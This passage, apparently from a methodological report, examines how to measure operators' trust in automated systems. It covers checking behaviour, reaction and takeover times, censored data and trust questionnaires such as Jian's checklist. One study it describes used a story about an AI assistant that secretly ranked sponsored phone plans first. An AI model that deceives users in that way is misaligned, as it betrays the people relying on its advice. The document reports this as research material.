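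Schuler tested how people adapt by having 125 university students act as drone operators. In each of 100 ten-second trials, they used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target, while an automated aid announced whether a set of images contained a threat. They could see only one display at a time, so checking the images meant neglecting the joystick task. Schuler randomly assigned the students to five groups of 25, which differed in how often the aid's alerts were correct. After every trial, the students rated their trust in the aid from 1 to 100.

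The table shows averages for the first and last quarters of the experiment.

| Alerts that were correct | Alerts checked | Accepted unseen | Dismissed unseen | Trust rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 66% → 59% | 26% → 6% | 8% → 36% | 48 → 48 |
| 33% | 63% → 54% | 32% → 18% | 5% → 28% | 55 → 47 |
| 46% | 85% → 65% | 15% → 29% | 0% → 5% | 60 → 52 |
| 57% | 65% → 40% | 30% → 53% | 5% → 7% | 57 → 58 |
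| 67% | 65% → 44% | 34% → 54% | 2% → 2% | 55 → 61 |

Checking fell in all five groups, but trust ratings did not change significantly over the experiment, which suggests that fewer checks did not mean more trust. In the group whose alerts were correct 46 per cent of the time, the average rating fell by 8 points while checking fell by 20. The number of checks alone also does not show whether students trusted the alerts. Students with the least accurate alerts stopped checking because they had begun to dismiss alerts unseen, and students with the most accurate alerts stopped because they had begun to accept them unseen.

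The points lost by checking offer a simpler explanation than trust. Schuler estimated that each check lowered the joystick score by 3.97 points, while a correct decision about a threat earned at most 5 points and a wrong one carried no penalty. Under Yang's rule, checking would be worthwhile only if the alert had more than a 79 per cent chance of being right and also more than a 79 per cent chance of being wrong, which is impossible. The students would have scored best by never checking, and many seem to have been learning this. Schuler's estimate is rough because it compares trials in which students chose to check with trials in which they didn't, and those who checked more may have been worse at the joystick task anyway.

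### Other reasons to check, or not to

Evidence from everyday use also suggests that checking and trust are only loosely connected. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 people, most of whom used chatbots daily, and found almost no correlation (*r* = 0.01) between generally trusting a chatbot's answers and double-checking them before acting. When Pyae excluded five people who had given the same response to all ten rating questions, the correlation became −0.12, which was still not statistically significant but was in the direction the usual theory predicts. Each variable came from a single question, and people may misjudge how often they check, so the survey is good evidence against a strong link but could easily have missed a weak one.

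Some kinds of query may even become more common as trust rises, such as requests for a better answer, since someone who asks for one presumably expects to get it. In the same survey, people who trusted the chatbot more were slightly more likely to ask it to rephrase or improve an answer (*r* = 0.23), although this link was not significant when Pyae used ranks instead of raw scores.

Boredom can also increase checking. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* cites evidence that verification may become normal when operators have too little to do. A heavier workload can reduce checking. In an experiment by Manzey and colleagues that Schuler describes, people ignored alarms when a second task became more demanding. Procedures also affect how often operators check. If the rules require an operator to view the video before sending a patrol, the number of views measures only whether the operator follows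 the rules.

New operators also check to learn how reliable the system is. The drone system's 10 missed vehicles can be found only by checking scenes where it raised no alert. An operator who never checks such scenes has no good basis for deciding how far to trust the system when it is silent, so frequent checks in the first week may be part of how operators calibrate their trust.

The pattern of an operator's checks is more useful than their number. If the drone system makes more errors in fog, an operator who checks 60 per cent of alerts in fog and 20 per cent in clear weather is responding to a real difference in capability. Another who checks 40 per cent in both conditions may have the same average but poor resolution. In experiments, people tend to check more where errors are more likely. In a meta-analysis of 22 studies, Schuler found that the share of alerts people checked fell by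 about half a percentage point for each additional percentage point of alerts that were correct, but only three of the studies supplied data for that estimate.

### Glances as checks

A driver supervising an automated car checks it mainly by looking at the road. Researchers can record this with an eye tracker, usually measuring how often or how long the driver looks at the road, or how long the driver looks elsewhere. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2016 study by Hergeth and colleagues that found a strong relationship between drivers' reported trust and how frequently they monitored the automation.

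That relationship may not hold over longer periods. Walker and colleagues describe an experiment in which 15 drivers used adaptive cruise control on ten drives over two months. The drivers' reported trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) cites separate four-week road trials of more advanced systems, in which drivers became more likely to be distracted from one week to the next. The systems and drivers were different, so the comparison is only suggestive, but monitoring may keep declining after trust stops rising.

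Monitoring systems in modern cars also interfere with the measure. Nkusi and colleagues fitted their driving simulator with a system of the kind regulators now require. It warned drivers when they looked away from the road for more than 5 seconds at a stretch, or for a total of 10 seconds within any 30-second period. A driver who looks back after 4.9 seconds may be worried about the traffic or may have learned how to avoid the warning. Single glance length then partly reflects the warning threshold, and testers comparing two cars with different thresholds could mistake the effect of the thresholds for a difference in trust.

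### When the system asks the operator

A system usually asks for help when its confidence in an output falls below a threshold that its designers chose. Suppose the drone system's confidence is below 70 per cent for 40 of its 1,000 outputs, and below 90 per cent for 150. If the designers raise the threshold from 70 to 90 per cent, the number of queries rises from 40 to 150, although the system's ability to recognise vehicles hasn't changed and the operator may trust it as much as before. A low number of queries doesn't show that the system is competent, because it doesn't ask about wrong outputs when its confidence in them is above the threshold.

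In *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, Schwarz, Brown and colleagues had twenty people each make two simulated motorway drives with the same five events: a work zone, missing lane markings, a sharp curve, a slow vehicle ahead and the exit. On one drive, the car handled the first three events itself and issued two takeover requests (messages asking the driver to resume control). On the other, it issued a request at all five. The number of requests depended entirely on how the researchers had programmed the car.

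A driver who takes over on request is doing what the system recommends, so if testers counted every takeover as an override, the less capable car would appear to attract far more distrust. Testers can avoid this by using a classification from Lu and colleagues, which Schwarz and colleagues cite. It separates transfers of control by whether the driver or the automation started them, and by whether they were optional or mandatory.

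Requests can influence trust because they show the operator what the system cannot do. Nkusi and colleagues considered two opposite effects of takeover requests. Drivers might realise that the car has limits and watch the road more carefully, or they might conclude that the car will always warn them when it reaches a limit, and watch less. Across two studies, 45 drivers each made five 25-minute drives through a simulated city. Only one study included limits that the car announced with a takeover request. The researchers concluded that such limits calibrated trust, sustained monitoring and improved drivers' interventions. A system that makes more requests may therefore give its operators a more accurate view of it, even if they trust it less.

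The number of permission requests also depends on settings. Users of some AI agents, for example, approve whole classes of command in advance. Wanting to be asked does not necessarily indicate distrust either. In Pyae's survey, 67 per cent of chatbot users preferred to approve actions before the chatbot carried them out, and this preference was, if anything, slightly stronger among people who trusted the chatbot more. Where operators can set the threshold for requests themselves, their chosen setting is better evidence of trust than the resulting number of requests.

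### Time to decide on a recommendation

A short decision time suggests trust only when the operator accepts the recommendation. An operator who no longer believes the alerts can dismiss one as quickly as a trusting operator can accept it. By the end of Schuler's experiment, the students who received the least accurate alerts were dismissing more than a third of them without looking. Testers should therefore time acceptances and rejections separately.

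Test reports should separate response times for decisions made with and without a check. Suppose operator C takes 2 seconds to decide on an alert without viewing the video and 12 seconds after viewing it. When C checks half of the alerts, the mean decision time is 7 seconds. If C later checks only a quarter, the mean falls to 4.5 seconds because C checks less often, not because C is faster at either kind of decision. A report that presented the checking rate and the mean decision time as independent signs of growing trust would therefore count the same evidence twice.

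Easy cases shorten decision times as well. A vehicle in an open field takes less thought than one under trees, whatever the operator thinks of the system. An operator who was already watching the scene may accept an alert immediately because it matches a conclusion they had already reached. To control for both, testers can show operators the same scenes in each trial and record whether they had looked at the scene beforehand. Even then, a very short time may mean that the operator did not read the recommendation, as probably happened with many of the routine approvals of AI agents' actions.

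### Time to react to a failure or a takeover request

Operators who trust the automation often stop watching it, so they tend to react slowly when something goes wrong. Walker and colleagues note that researchers often interpret slow or inadequate responses to failures as overtrust. *Trust, risk perception, and intention to use autonomous vehicles*, a review of research on self-driving cars, cites an experiment by Körber and colleagues on promoting trust as evidence that overtrust can make drivers perform worse when they take over from the automation.

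Other studies have not found a consistent effect, and *Measurement of Trust in Automation* notes that some researchers advise caution in using reaction time to measure trust. The results probably differ partly because studies time responses to different events. Nkusi and colleagues distinguish a system limit, which the car announces with a message and a sound, from a system failure, in which the car still appears to be in control but does not respond to the traffic. Drivers have to notice a failure before they can react to it, so their reaction time depends heavily on whether they were watching. The announcement of a limit reaches drivers whether or not they were watching, which should reduce the difference in reaction time between attentive and inattentive drivers.

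The design of a request can affect response times much more than trust is likely to. Schwarz and colleagues cite a test-track study in which drivers took an average of 2.3 seconds to respond to a single urgent alert, but 17 seconds to respond to one that began with a notice to prepare and became more urgent in stages. The staged alert included a countdown, which probably encouraged drivers to wait, so the slower responses are not evidence that they trusted the car more.

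Drivers who take over more slowly may be taking more care. In a simulator study that Schwarz and colleagues describe, drivers received a takeover request either 5 or 7 seconds before an obstacle. With 5 seconds they braked more often and had less time to check their blind spots, while with 7 seconds they used some of the extra time to decide what to do.

Researchers also have to decide when a takeover ends. Schwarz and colleagues found that drivers took another 15 to 25 seconds to return to normal driving after physically taking control. A driver who grabs the wheel within 2 seconds without knowing what is happening records a shorter reaction time than one who looks up first and then steers correctly.

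Several takeover studies have measured trust alongside these times, but they do not all measure the same attitude. Schwarz and colleagues asked drivers 18 times how comfortable they felt, and used the answers to approximate trust. Some drivers were comfortable throughout, others became steadily more comfortable, and the rest started out uneasy but their comfort soon levelled off. Walker and colleagues argue that researchers should distinguish trust clearly from perceived comfort. A driver may feel uncomfortable because the car brakes harshly, yet fully expect it to stop in time.

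*Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks* collected trust ratings and recorded where drivers looked during the 20 seconds before a takeover request. Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, used eye movements from only the last 5 seconds. A driver who watched a film for 15 seconds and then looked up at the road would seem mostly distracted over the 20-second window but fully attentive over the 5-second one. Either window helps testers distinguish drivers who reacted slowly because they were looking elsewhere from those who were watching but hesitated. The usual explanation of why trust slows reactions fits only the inattentive drivers.

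Each operator can react to a first, unexpected failure only once. After that, they know the system can fail and will probably watch it more closely. Averaging their reactions to the first and later failures would mix the behaviour that testers want to observe with the operator's response to having been surprised.

### Why the two times must stay separate

An average of decision and reaction times can conceal a large change in behaviour. Suppose an operator makes ten decisions on recommendations and responds to ten failures at the start of a trial, and does the same again a month later:

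| | Mean decision time | Mean reaction time | Mean of all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 5 seconds |
| After a month | 3 seconds | 7 seconds | 5 seconds |

The operator now accepts recommendations much faster and notices failures much later. Together, these changes suggest that trust has risen, perhaps too far, but they leave the combined mean response time unchanged.

In practice, recommendations usually far outnumber failures. With 180 decisions and 5 failures, the combined mean would fall from about 7.8 to 3.1 seconds, which looks like a clear improvement even though the operator takes more than three times as long to react when something goes wrong.

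### Time for the system to obey an override

Override latency is the time between an operator's command and the system carrying it out. When a drone operator orders the aircraft to turn back, the signal may have to travel by satellite, and the software may finish its current manoeuvre first. These delays affect controllability, which is how well a person can direct or stop the system when necessary, but they do not reflect the operator's attitude.

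Link delay can contaminate measures of the operator's reaction time if the log records only the failure and the moment at which control changed hands. An operator who reacts in 3 seconds over a link with a 0.2-second delay has the same total, 3.2 seconds, as one who reacts in 2 seconds over a link with a 1.2-second delay. Reaction time can be separated from delay if the log also records when the operator gave the command.

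A long delay may also change how people behave. Walker and colleagues propose that trust calibration should account for whether drivers expect to be able to regain control when they want it. If a drone takes several seconds to obey, a sensible operator will intervene earlier and more often as a precaution, so the override rate will rise even if the operator's opinion of the drone's judgement is unchanged. If the delay is even longer, the operator may stop trying to intervene.

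An average is a poor summary of override latency, because one very slow response at the wrong moment can cause an accident. Testers should report the longest delay and the share of commands that exceed a stated limit. The limit depends on how much time the operator has. In the simulator that Nkusi and colleagues used, the car warned drivers 4 seconds before switching off its automation. If a driver had 4 seconds to avoid an obstacle, an override latency of 1 second would use up a quarter of that time.

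### Skewed times and people who never respond

Human response times are almost always skewed. Nobody can respond in less than a few tenths of a second, but there is no upper limit, so most times cluster near the lower end and a few are very long. Those few can raise the mean well above the typical time. The median, which half of the responses exceed, is less sensitive to them. Researchers can also transform the data before analysis, for example by taking logarithms. Schwarz and colleagues used Box-Cox transformations, a family that includes the logarithm, to bring their data closer to the bell-shaped distribution that many statistical tests assume.

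Long response times may matter most for measuring trust, because they may come from operators who had stopped watching. The median can be 2 seconds whether every operator responded within 3 seconds or a quarter of them took 20. Testers should therefore report a high percentile along with the median, such as the time within which 90 per cent of operators responded.

Operators who never respond are harder to account for, because they have no reaction time to average. Suppose ten operators face a silent failure in a test that stops after 10 seconds. Eight respond, after 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7, 1.9, 2.2, 2.6 and 3.4 seconds, and two do nothing. A tester might leave those two out and report a mean of 2.0 seconds. After a month of trouble-free operation, the same ten face another silent failure. Only four respond, after 1.2, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.7 seconds, and the tester reports a mean of 1.45 seconds. Reactions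 seem to have become faster, but six of the ten operators missed the failure.

Statisticians call the missing times censored. The tester knows only that these operators would have taken more than 10 seconds, and that information belongs in the analysis. With all ten operators included, the median rises from 2.05 seconds in the first test to more than 10 seconds in the second. The tester can't calculate a mean, but can report that the share of operators who responded within 10 seconds fell from 80 to 40 per cent.

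If every test stops at the same point, these simple calculations are enough. When the limits vary, perhaps because some failures leave the operator 5 seconds to act and others 15, testers need survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for studies that end while some patients are still alive. It estimates the share of people who have not yet responded at each moment, using everyone still under observation. These methods usually assume that the reason for stopping is unrelated to how soon the person would have responded, which is false if, for example, an experimenter stops a drive because the driver appears to be asleep.

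Replacing missing times with a cut-off loses information in a different way. *Effects of automation trust in drivers' visual distraction during automation* measured how quickly drivers braked after a signal and scored any response later than 2.1 seconds as incorrect. This keeps slow drivers in the data but gives the same score to someone who brakes after 2.2 seconds and someone who never brakes. If testers averaged only the correct responses, the mean could not exceed 2.1 seconds, however inattentive the drivers were.

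Excluded trials deserve as much attention as analysed ones. Wan and colleagues ran 168 takeover trials with 42 people and analysed 108 valid trials from 27 of them. Excluding a trial because the eye tracker lost the driver's pupils probably does little harm to an estimate of reaction time, but excluding one because the driver failed to take over would remove the kind of case that a test for overtrust is supposed to find.

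## Trust questionnaires

Most researchers ask people about their trust directly instead of inferring it from behaviour. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, cite an estimate that 89 per cent of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires.

Answers to trust questionnaires depend heavily on which statements researchers put to people, so two questionnaires can give different results for the same operators and system.

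### Building and scoring a scale

A trust scale is a list of statements, called items, about a system. The respondent rates each one, often from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The most widely used scale, a checklist that Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published in 2000, has twelve items, including "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive."

Five of the twelve items are negative, so a high number indicates distrust. To combine them with the other seven, the scorer reverses them by subtracting each rating from 8:

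*trust score = (sum of 7 positive ratings + sum of 5 reversed ratings) / 12*

Mixing positive and negative items limits how much people who don't read them can distort the results. Someone who marks 7 for every item scores 4.5, and someone who marks 1 scores 3.5, both near the middle of the scale. If all the items were positive, they would score 7 and 1.

Researchers then check internal consistency, which is how far the items agree with one another. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form, for *k* items with an average correlation of *r*, it is:

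*alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)*

Razin and Feigh's (2023) meta-analysis of trust questionnaires, *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, recommends an alpha above 0.7 for an experimental scale and above 0.8 for an established one. It also recommends keeping alpha below 0.95, or even 0.9, because a higher value suggests that the items repeat each other.

Cronbach's alpha rises with the number of items, even if the items correlate no more strongly with one another. If the average correlation between items is 0.3, alpha is 0.56 for three items and 0.84 for twelve. A high alpha also doesn't show that the items measure a single thing. Suppose the checklist's five negative items correlate at 0.8 with one another, as do its seven positive items, but the negative items don't correlate with the positive ones. Alpha would be 0.88, even though the checklist would measure two unrelated things.

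Factor analysis can reveal a split between trust and distrust items. Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, analysed 503 completed copies of Jian's checklist from six US Army experiments with autonomous agents. Ratings of "dependable" and "reliable" correlated at 0.90, but ratings of "confident" and "wary" correlated at only 0.27, even with "wary" reverse-scored. Researchers use factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying quantities, or factors, that would produce such a pattern, and to estimate how strongly each item reflects each factor. An exploratory analysis estimates the number of factors from the data, while a confirmatory analysis tests a structure the researchers specified in advance.

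### How Jian's checklist came about

Earlier researchers had mostly written their questionnaires from theory. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues started with a list of candidate words instead, as described in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998), a report for the US Air Force that preceded the published checklist. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English judged whether 138 words from dictionaries, thesauri and older questionnaires were related to trust. The students also wrote their own descriptions of trust and distrust, which supplied another 38 words. The researchers discarded 60 words as irrelevant or ambiguous. They report that 96 remained, although their other figures imply 116.

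Next, 120 students rated how closely each word related to trust or to distrust. Some were thinking of automated systems, others of people, and the rest of trust in general. For automated systems, the correlation between a word's average trust rating and its average distrust rating was −0.95. Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposites and that one score is enough for both.

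Another study used the 30 words with the strongest positive or negative connection to trust. Thirty students, ten for each kind of trust, rated the similarity of all 435 possible pairs. A cluster analysis then joined the most similar words into groups, and the groups into larger groups. The researchers chose to stop at a point that gave roughly as many groups as an earlier factor analysis had. They wrote one item for each of the twelve groups. "Cruel" and "harm" became an item about harmful outcomes. "Familiarity" was the only word in its group and became "I am familiar with the system". "Love" and "friendship" were grouped with "honesty" and "promise" under the item "The system is reliable".

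The groups of words behind the checklist therefore rest on ten people's judgements. No participant rated a machine, and Jian and colleagues wrote that the scale still needed validation. Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, which assesses questionnaires for research on people and robots, found that the development of the checklist met 6 of 13 guidelines. They could not establish whether anyone had tested the finished statements before publication. The reviewers assessed how Jian and colleagues made the scale, so later studies could still show that it works.

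### The other main scales

Most other scales start from a theory of what trust consists of, and the dimensions they cover vary widely.

| Scale | Items and answers | Dimensions | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jian's checklist | 12 items, 1 to 7 | One originally; trust and distrust in later analyses | Automated systems in general |
| Madsen and Gregor | 25 items, 12-point answers | Reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith, personal attachment | Computer systems, especially those that give advice |
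| Chancey's adaptation | Items from three of Madsen and Gregor's dimensions | Performance, process, purpose | Automation that gives alerts |
| Schaefer's human-robot scale | 40 items, or 14 in a short form, 0 to 100 per cent | One overall score | Robots, before and after people work with them |
| Trust of Automated Systems Test | 9 items, 1 to 7 | Understanding, performance | Automated systems, including military ones |
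| Körber's scale | 19 items, 1 to 5 | Six, including reliability, understanding and developers' intentions | Automation, including automated driving |
| Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust | 16 items in its first version, 0 to 7 or "does not fit" | Reliable, capable, ethical, sincere | Robots and other artificial agents |
| Short Trust in Automation Scale | 3 items, 1 to 7 | One | Repeated measurement during a task |

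Madsen and Gregor (2000) asked experienced computer users which factors they associated with trust, then refined the list against existing theories. Chancey and colleagues (2017) took three of the resulting dimensions and matched reliability to Lee and See's performance, understandability to their process, and faith to their purpose. The last match is loose, because having faith in a system means believing in it beyond the evidence, not judging whether one is using it for what its designers intended.

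Kristin Schaefer's scale asks people to estimate what percentage of the time a robot will act in a certain way or have a certain quality. This suits items about performance, because an operator can compare an answer such as "reliable 90 per cent of the time" with the robot's record. An answer such as "friendly 60 per cent of the time" is harder to interpret.

The Institute for Defense Analyses developed the Trust of Automated Systems Test for people who use systems such as aircraft that take control to avoid hitting the ground. Porter and Fealing (2022) explain in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* that researchers could until recently judge trust only by watching how much people relied on a system. The test's nine items cover how well operators understand the system and how well they think it performs. Testers should report the two parts separately, because an operator may understand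 a system well and know that it is bad, and averaging a high score for understanding with a low one for performance would give a middling score that describes neither.

Moritz Körber's scale measures both trust and several factors that contribute to it. Some of its items concern the system's reliability and the developers' intentions, which are parts of perceived trustworthiness. Others concern the respondent's general propensity to trust. Only two are directly about trust in the particular system. A single average of all 19 would mix these together, and a group of naturally trusting operators could raise it even if the system were no more trustworthy. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) rates the scale's development at 62 per cent, above the 46 per cent for Jian's checklist. Unlike Jian and colleagues, Körber gave a definition of trust, namely a willingness to be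 vulnerable to the automation's actions, but the reviewers found that the final items do not capture it.

The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, by Daniel Ullman and Bertram Malle, covers moral qualities as well as competence. Its "does not fit" option lets operators decline to rate a system on qualities they think don't apply to it, such as sincerity. Without that option, they have to pick a number, and the tester can't distinguish it from a considered opinion.

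### One dimension or two

Researchers still disagree about whether distrust is just the low end of trust. Reversing the negative items and averaging all twelve makes sense if it is, but otherwise the average hides information. Suppose drone operator D thinks the system is excellent at finding vehicles but suspects that it will eventually cause harm, and so marks 6 for every item, positive or negative. Operator E, who has no strong feelings, marks 4 for every positive item and averages 3.2 on the negative ones, which gives E the same overall score as D, 4.3.

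Jian and colleagues' correlation of −0.95 doesn't settle whether trust and distrust are opposite ends of one scale, because it describes what words mean rather than how people feel about a machine. Someone may find a colleague honest about money and deceitful about working hours, even though "honest" and "deceitful" are opposites.

When people rate actual or described systems, their answers to the checklist usually form two factors. Wright and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Spain and colleagues, in which 60 students completed the checklist after each of three monitoring tasks. Two separate but related factors fitted their answers best. Scharowski and colleagues tested the checklist on 1,485 people who watched trustworthy and untrustworthy versions of an automated vehicle and a chatbot. A one-factor model fitted poorly, but a two-factor model was acceptable. *Psychometric properties of the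 Chinese version* also reports two factors in a translation of the checklist, with samples of 310 and 508 adults.

In Wright and colleagues' Army data, the correlation between the trust and distrust factors was 0.56 across all 503 forms, and 0.69 when they used only one form from each of 91 people. The correlations are positive because the researchers reverse-scored the negative items. People who trusted the agent more tended to distrust it less, but there were many exceptions.

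Before the analysis, Wright and colleagues removed 101 of 604 forms, including some that were incomplete or had been filled in within six seconds. They also removed forms that gave the same rating to most of the positive and most of the negative items, treating such answers as contradictory. But a person who feels both strong trust and strong distrust, like operator D, would answer this way. Removing these forms should have made trust and distrust look more like opposites than they are, but two factors still appeared.

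A simpler explanation for the two factors is the wording. All the distrust items are negative and all the trust items are positive, so people who respond differently to negative statements in general would produce the same split. McGrath, Lack and colleagues also found two factors in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), but could not rule out this explanation or the possibility that both factors reflect a broader attitude of trust. Translating the questionnaire doesn't resolve this, because the negative items stay negative. Researchers could test the effect of wording by adding a plain negative item about performance, such as "The system is unreliable". If it grouped with "deceptive" and "underhanded" rather than with "reliable", the wording would be the likely cause.

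McGrath and colleagues nevertheless consider a single score suitable, partly because the checklist has high internal consistency (alpha = 0.94). The high alpha is weak support, since a checklist made up of two unrelated sets of items could have an alpha nearly as high.

Evidence from outside the checklist is more useful. In one of the Army experiments, 20 people worked with a target-recognition agent and also judged how reliable it was. Their trust scores were significantly related to perceived reliability in all four trials, but their distrust scores were in only one. With 20 people, a real relationship can easily fail to reach significance, so the difference may be smaller than it looks. Still, operators could plausibly consider a system incompetent without considering it underhanded. When operators had to supply the agent's missing reasoning themselves, average trust fell from 5.16 to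 4.50 and average distrust rose from 2.14 to 2.55. Wright and colleagues stress that the two scores moved differently, but exact opposites would also move in different directions, so this result does little to show whether there are two dimensions.

The case for two separate attitudes is therefore incomplete, but testers can already report the averages of the positive and negative items separately. They lose nothing by doing this, because they can still combine the averages later. Operator D's averages would be 6 and 6, and operator E's would be 4 and 3.2.

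### When two scales disagree

*Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2024) compares Jian's checklist with Chancey's scale. It combines four experiments in which 129 students did flight-simulator tasks aided by an imperfect alarm and completed both questionnaires. Because the students answered more than once, the analysis separated differences between people from changes in the same person.

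The two scales were only weakly related. Jian's positive items predicted all three of Chancey's dimensions, with small to medium effects, but the negative items predicted none. The scales also led to different conclusions about workload. In one experiment, students gave higher ratings on Jian's checklist when doing three tasks at once than when doing two, while Chancey's scale showed no difference. In another, a heavier workload lowered trust on Chancey's scale but not on Jian's.

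Razin and Feigh are more optimistic, and argue that a common model of trust is emerging. They mapped the terms of the most cited and best validated questionnaires onto one another and combined the statistical models from experiments that had used them. They expect the various scales to capture different facets of the common model. Yamani and colleagues' results are compatible with that view, but if the facets are so weakly related, testers can't substitute one scale for another or compare scores between scales. Yamani and colleagues' comparison used students and a simple alarm, so the two scales may agree better for systems that do more.

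Changing the wording of a scale can also change what it measures. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications on trust in AI alter the items of an existing questionnaire, for instance by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". Researchers rarely test the altered version, although people judge a technology differently depending on what it is called. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which examines studies that used Jian's checklist, warns that altering a validated questionnaire can easily undo its validation. A defence tester who replaces "the system" with the crew's nickname for its drone may therefore change what the scale measures.

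### Short scales, single questions and home-made ones

A long questionnaire is impractical during a task. If each item takes 5 seconds, completing Jian's 12-item checklist after every one of the drone system's 180 alerts would take three hours. A three-item questionnaire would take 45 minutes, and a single item would take 15. Researchers therefore usually give the full checklist at the end of a task or block. By then, a recent failure may affect the ratings more than a long period of good performance before it.

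The questions can also change the attitude they are meant to measure. An operator who has never thought of the drone system as deceptive may begin to wonder after being asked several times whether it is. Pausing the task for a questionnaire gives operators time to reconsider their last decision, which they might not do in normal use.

McGrath and colleagues developed the Short Trust in Automation Scale to reduce the burden of answering the full checklist. Using data from 540 people, they selected three items, on confidence, reliability and trust, that agreed best with the whole checklist and with people's stated intention to follow a system's recommendation. They then gave either the long or the short version to new participants, who read a short story about an AI assistant that had recommended a phone plan.

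| What the story changed | Participants | Scale | Average, bad assistant | Average, good assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 182 | 12 items | 3.45 | 5.05 |
| Performance | 182 | 3 items | 2.66 | 5.22 |
| Integrity | 180 | 12 items | 3.19 | 4.79 |
| Integrity | 180 | 3 items | 2.92 | 5.30 |

Each row covers about half of the participants in its study. Both versions clearly distinguished good assistants from bad ones, and the short version did so at least as well as the other. However, the test was not hard, because nobody used the assistant and each story described a plainly good or plainly bad experience.

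Both versions also predicted whether people intended to follow the assistant's advice. But someone who has just agreed with "I can trust the AI assistant" is likely to respond consistently to a statement such as "I would follow the system's recommendation". McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that intentions are not behaviour and call for tests with real decisions.

The short scale's alpha was 0.97, which is too high by Razin and Feigh's standard. By the formula, that alpha corresponds to an average correlation between items of about 0.92, so the three items are nearly the same question. The score is therefore consistent but narrow. The high correlation also suggests that one item alone would do almost as well when time is very short.

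Single questions are already common. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people rated their trust on a continuous line after each of 40 recognition trials with an automated aid, which would have been hard with a full questionnaire. Repeated ratings show changes that a rating at the end would miss. However, researchers cannot check a single question for internal consistency, and a misreading or a slip of the finger affects the whole score. If there is time for a second question, Lee and Moray's question about self-confidence adds more than another about trust.

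McGrath and colleagues note that researchers most often use measures of their own. Such a measure can suit a particular system better than any published scale. For example, no standard questionnaire includes a question about whether drone operators trust the absence of an alert as much as an alert, though a tester may want to know this. But a new measure has no record of earlier use, so it is hard to say whether an average of 5 is unusual or whether people understood the questions as intended. A tester can get some of the advantages of both by using a validated scale unchanged and adding a few questions specific to the system, scored separately.

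Testers may want to exclude the item "I am familiar with the system" from the twelve-item checklist's score. It had the weakest connection with the other items in both McGrath and colleagues' studies and Wright and colleagues' data. An operator can be very familiar with a system they don't trust. If training raised everyone's familiarity rating from 2 to 6 and left all other ratings unchanged, the average trust score would rise by a third of a point.

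### Treating ratings as measurements

Researchers who average ratings assume that the steps on the scale are equal, so that moving from 4 to 5 represents the same change in trust as moving from 6 to 7. Statisticians call a scale with equal steps an interval scale. On an ordinal scale, a higher number means more trust, but the steps may differ in size. It is safest to treat a single rating from 1 to 7 as ordinal. Many people may be reluctant to choose "extremely", for example, so the last step could represent a larger change than the others.

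Unequal steps between the points on a rating scale can reverse a comparison between two systems. Suppose ten operators rate two systems on one item. All ten give system X a 5, so its average is 5.0. Six give system Y a 3 and four give it a 7, so its average is 4.6, and X appears to be more trusted. If the step from 6 to 7 were three times as large as the others, each 7 would count as a 9, and the same ratings would give Y the higher average, 5.4.

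Averaging several items makes uneven steps less of a problem if they fall in different places on different items, but it doesn't help if people avoid 7 on all of them. Schaefer's percentages and the continuous line in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* look more like interval scales, but equal distances on a page don't guarantee equal differences in attitude.

Researchers usually average the ratings anyway, and for scales with many items, methods that use only the order of the answers often lead to the same conclusions. A tester can run both and be cautious if the results differ. It also helps to report how many operators gave each answer. For system Y, six operators gave 3 and four gave 7, and a commander who saw only the average of 4.6 would not know that the crews are divided.

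Even on an interval scale, ratings from different people would be hard to compare, because one operator's 5 may express as much trust as another's 6. Comparing the same operator's ratings of two versions of a system avoids most of this problem, since the operator presumably uses the numbers in a similar way both times. That assumption is less safe over a longer period. An operator who has since worked with a much better system may rate the old one lower even though it performs as well as before.

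### What only the operator can report

A drone operator who rejects alerts may think the system is inaccurate, or may think it is accurate but that its manufacturer tuned it to produce impressive numbers of detections. The first is a judgement about performance, and the second is about integrity and purpose. Both could produce the same log of overrides, but better image recognition might satisfy only the operator who thinks the system is inaccurate.

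In McGrath and colleagues' stories, one assistant recommended a phone plan with poor reception, and another put sponsored plans at the top of its list without saying so. Their average scores on the three-item scale were 2.66 and 2.92, respectively. The scale was sensitive to the second assistant's breach of integrity, but testers can't tell from its items which kind of failure lowered the score. The full checklist includes "The system has integrity" and "The system is deceptive", and the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust has dimensions for ethics and sincerity. Testers who want to know why trust is low need to include items like these and report them separately.

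In one of the experiments that Yamani and colleagues reanalysed, a heavier workload lowered students' ratings of an automated alarm's performance (what it did) and process (how it worked), but not of its purpose (what it was for). Testers could not have inferred this from the number of alerts that students accepted.

Questionnaires can also cover situations that didn't occur in the test. If it was never foggy, the log contains no evidence of how operators would behave in fog, but testers can ask the operators whether they would trust the system then. The answer is only a prediction, and people often predict their own behaviour badly, but it may still show that the operators don't know the system performs poorly in fog.

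Trust questionnaires also depend on operators being willing to answer honestly. A crew that expects its commander to read the forms, or knows that the programme's future depends on the results, has reasons to report more trust than it feels. Anonymous forms reduce this pressure but make it impossible to match answers to each operator's log, unless someone outside the chain of command assigns code numbers and keeps the list linking them to names.

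### Whether any score is enough

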